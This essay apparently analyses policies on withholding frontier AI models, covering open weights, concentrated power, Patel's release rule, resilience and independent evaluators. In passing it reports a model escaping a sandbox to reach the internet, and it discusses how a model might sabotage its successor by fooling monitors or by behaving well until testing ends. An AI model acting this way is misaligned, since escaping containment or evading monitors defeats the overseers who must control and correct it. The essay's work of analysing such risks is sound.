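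Whether AI is like this depends on the capability. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Nothing GLM‑5.3 has made possible since August approaches that scale, and software can be repaired. A model that enabled one person to cause a pandemic would be a much better example. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance.

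Bostrom's argument also gives only limited support to a temporary head start. In his account, a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford a technology that protects them. A head start helps if it gives defenders enough time to develop one. Otherwise it only postpones the disaster, and somebody has to control the capability permanently or make sure that nobody builds it. Permanent control could have serious drawbacks. Bostrom thinks civilisation would need real-time surveillance of everyone in the world to have a general ability to cope with black balls. Whoever ran that surveillance would have the kind of power that Howard fears, and some of the people watched might become more willing to attack.

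Bostrom suggests milder measures for limited dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need to own DNA-synthesis machines. Anthropic provides Mythos models in the same way.

### How many holders

The lone attacker is a reason to have few holders, and the abuse of power by a monopolist is a reason to have more. A rough model shows how the two dangers trade off. Let *a* be the yearly chance that any one holder causes a catastrophe through misuse or a leak, and let *c* be the yearly chance that a sole holder abuses its power with equally bad results. Assume that *n* holders check one another, so that the chance of such an abuse falls to *c/n*. When the risks are small,

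*total risk ≈ a · n + c/n*

This is lowest when *n* is the square root of *c/a*. The inputs below are invented.

| Risk from each holder (*a*) | Risk from a monopolist (*c*) | Safest number of holders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 100 |

If two people's estimates of how dangerous each holder is differ by a factor of a hundred, their preferred numbers of holders will differ by only a factor of ten. Neither will want a monopoly or a free download. Howard would object that the model leaves out how additional users help defence, which would lower *a* as *n* grows. That criticism is fair where defence works well, as it does for much software.

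An organisation that uses a model through an interface counts as a holder when the concern is misuse, but not when the concern is concentrated power. By June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, and any of them could have misused it. But they did little to check Anthropic's power, because Anthropic could have cut off every one of them. The ability to cut off access limits the damage from a stolen password, but it also keeps control with Anthropic. Organisations are independent holders in the sense that matters for coups only if several of them have weights that nobody else can withdraw.

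### Whether open weights spread power

In his reply to Baker, Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because more computing power produces more capable systems. He says open weights help somewhat but mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, roughly the leading AI companies and perhaps hardware makers.

Amodei is right that equal access to a model does not make its users equal. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a university can run a thousand times as many copies. But the inequality is even greater if the university has no access to the model at all. His argument therefore shows that open weights are not enough to prevent concentration, but not that they make it worse. Open weights also remove the developer's ability to cut people off.

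For some users, that independence matters more than capability. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) describes a dissident who needs help planning a protest by morning. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them and a spy can steal them. She also may not have a bank card that the company accepts. A model that runs on her own computer avoids these problems. Gladstein has worked with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists to use AI, and reports that the activists have built apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for communicating when the internet is down.

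He concedes that running AI locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't power the assistants activists need. The largest open models need dozens of specialised chips. An activist who rents those chips has to trust the company that owns them, though she can choose one outside her government's reach.

Gladstein's case is a strong objection to a ban on open weights but a weaker one to Project Glasswing, which didn't prevent anyone from publishing a model. The dissident needs privacy and a competent assistant, not the ability to write browser exploits, so a downloadable model some months behind the best would serve her well. But one policy could lead to the other, because an advocate who wants a longer head start has a reason to stop other developers from publishing, and that would hurt the dissident.

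### Patel's rule

The podcaster Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He would add an industry-wide condition that a company cannot use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days.

Patel expects companies to release less and less of what they have. A public release takes work on filters, legal questions and features that AI research doesn't need, and it may provoke voters who fear for their jobs. Selling today's model also becomes less rewarding compared with reaching superintelligence first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel's figures from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic now accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than a tenth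 in the first half of the year. The fund also estimates that over 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

Brinton had proposed a similar rule a week earlier in *If it's not safe for the public*. He used a METR chart to calculate how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones between late February and late September. The average gap was about 5 points on a capability index, or 5.4 counting the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. The gap grew because the June directive kept Fable 5 from the public while the company still had its internal models.

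Secrecy does not always keep information from rivals, though even its critics often assume that it does. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project were reporting to Moscow while most members of Congress knew nothing about it.

Patel's main argument is that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to let the public use it shouldn't trust it to build the next generation of AI. He compares the company to someone who thinks his pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

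Whether the inference holds depends on why the model is too dangerous. A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks would help a terrorist make a weapon if it were public, but it would do good research in a laboratory with honest and careful staff, because the danger comes from its users. A model that deceives its users and escapes from its test environment is more dangerous in the laboratory, where it could corrupt the training of its successor. Patel's comparison with the pit bull applies only to the second kind of model.

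Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user making a bioweapon can't be relied on to catch a swarm of rogue agents. But a monitor may get more chances to catch a rogue agent than to catch a malicious user. Suppose the public has a billion conversations with a model every day and one in a million is an attempt at serious harm. Safeguards that stop 99.9% of these 1,000 attempts still let one through each day. Inside the company, a model that wanted to sabotage its successor might need to take 20 suspicious steps. A monitor that caught each step only half the time, independently of the others, would miss all 20 about once in a million tries. So a monitor that is too weak to protect the public could still work well inside the company. Patel could fairly answer that the steps are not independent, because a model that has found a way to fool the monitor can use it 20 times, and so can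 every copy.

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because attackers could misuse it, and the inference is weakest in that case. But Bau also recounts that the model broke out of a sandbox and reached the open internet, which a researcher discovered when it emailed him. That experience gives Anthropic reason to worry about its own use of the model as well.

It is just as doubtful that 90 days of public use without incident would show that a model was fit to build its successor. AdamYedidia, who otherwise likes the proposal, is not convinced that it would. If a billion conversations pass without a certain failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure occurs in fewer than about three in a billion similar conversations. But that estimate doesn't carry over to AI research, which is a different kind of use. Patel even suggests that public models might refuse to do advanced AI research,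 so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. The public would then not be testing the models on that research at all. A model that was hiding its aims would also have good reason to behave well until the test was over.

The proposal has benefits that don't depend on the inference. It would limit how far a company's private tools could get ahead of everyone else's, and it would let the public see what was coming. It also leaves room for trusted insiders. Patel accepts that companies should first build safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and his rule would let Anthropic use Mythos for research once Fable had been out for long enough. Defenders could still have had Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so it could have used Mythos 5 to develop a successor from 7 September, or from 26 September if the 19-day suspension didn't count towards the wait. It could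 not have used Mythos Preview for this, since that model never had a public version.

But Patel's rule would tempt developers to call their models safe too early. At present a developer loses little by describing a model as too dangerous to release, because it can still use the model itself. Under the rule, its own research would have to wait. Somebody independent would therefore have to judge whether a model was ready. Distillers would also get 90 days with each new model before its developer could build on it. Even if the model refused requests about AI research, they could still copy its coding skill.

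The rule could cause a substantial delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) criticizes Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait as hopelessly short. For the sake of argument, the article supposes that six more generations of Claude lie ahead once AI takes over its own improvement. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six of 90 days about 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because a company can keep working with its older models while it waits. Lifland's estimate of the delay from a 60-to-90-day rule was much lower, at about two months.

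### Resilience instead of control

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, share Anthropic's prediction that highly capable models will remain widely available, but draw a different conclusion. They want to reduce risks by means other than aligning models and preventing their spread. They say resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, "must become central".

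Resilience doesn't require anyone to decide whom to trust, which is an advantage over both sides' policies. A hospital's backups are equally useful against a criminal using Kimi, a corrupt insider using Mythos or a model that has escaped from OpenAI's tests, and they give nobody more power.

The approach is less helpful against a coup, because backups can't restore constitutional government. It also doesn't answer Bostrom's argument in cases where a single successful attack would be catastrophic. And organisations may become less resilient as they adopt AI. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that relies on one developer's model to run its network is vulnerable to losing that model, and in June a government order switched off two such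 models overnight.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will transform society as suddenly as many AI executives expect, because people and organisations change slowly. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If such research stays difficult for AI, exclusive access will widen a leader's advantage less, and there will be more time for resilience and competition to take effect, although Amodei expects much less time for either.

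### Expiry dates

The simplest way to keep a restriction from becoming permanent is to set an end date. The date should apply to a capability, such as writing a working exploit for a current browser, whichever model has it. A date for a single model would achieve little, because insiders would have a better model by then.

Even then, a constant delay can give insiders a growing advantage. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a six-month wait lets insiders complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as the public can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same wait lets them complete tasks eight times as long. People who want to limit the difference in power would have to shorten the wait as progress accelerated, just when safety testing might need more time.

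A fixed date is also risky for capabilities that defenders can't prepare for, as in much of biology. It would be safer to let each restriction lapse unless an independent body renews it and publishes the reason. The developer would then have to keep justifying the restriction, which would be hard to do for something that anyone can download.

### Independent gatekeepers

An independent body could decide when to renew a restriction, whom to admit and whether insiders are behaving. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that rules can constrain both the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can verify. Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and he would like the law to require them. In his reply to Baker, he also supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google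 DeepMind for a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is mainly about money and enforcement. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who works in its office, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Banks accept resident supervisors because governments require them to. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, is an example of what can happen when an auditor depends on its client. Karpf also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

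METR and Redwood Research did publish embarrassing findings about OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, so evaluators without legal powers can be useful. But OpenAI had invited them, and a company with something worse to hide might not invite anyone. Most of Karpf's objections would no longer apply if an industry levy funded the evaluators, the company could not remove them, and they could publish without its consent. Barring evaluators from joining the company for some years afterwards would address the concern about job offers, though it would also make good evaluators harder to recruit.

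Howard's deeper objection is that a board with the final say over access to the most powerful technology could itself become the most powerful group in the world. In his reply to Baker, Amodei answers a similar worry by comparing institutions to courts. A court can seem stuffy and elitist, but it protects vulnerable people better than a mob does, because at its best it gives power to rules rather than individuals. This is persuasive about good courts, which publish their reasons and hear appeals. The government did neither when it made its decisions about access in June. One safeguard would be to divide the work, so that one body tests models, another decides who gets them, and ordinary courts hear complaints.

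### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about facts. Advocates of restriction tend to think that a few malicious people with a capable model could do enormous damage before anyone stopped them, while critics expect a large number of defenders to keep the damage tolerable. So far, the evidence from software favors the critics. There is no comparable evidence for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, and nobody should want to gather it by releasing one.

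They also disagree about whether a lead in AI will keep growing. Privileged access is unlikely to make a company stronger than a state if followers stay only a few months behind, but Howard's fear becomes much more realistic if exclusive models speed up research enough to leave followers behind. Researchers could track this by measuring the gap between internal and public models, if companies let them.

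Better measurements would not fully settle the disagreement, because people also weigh the harms differently. Some may think that a permanent loss of self-government would be as bad as the deaths of millions, and accept a greater risk of attacks to avoid it, while others may think that nothing justifies a greater risk of mass death. People also disagree about whether, when the evidence is poor, the burden of proof falls on the developer who wants to withhold a model or on the public that wants to use it.

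A critic may object to Anthropic having an exclusive model because he doubts the company can be trusted not to misuse it, and audits might reassure him. Another might object even if he knew for certain that Anthropic would never misuse the model, because he thinks people are not free while they depend on the goodwill of a company they can't remove. No audit could answer that objection, because it doesn't depend on the company behaving badly.
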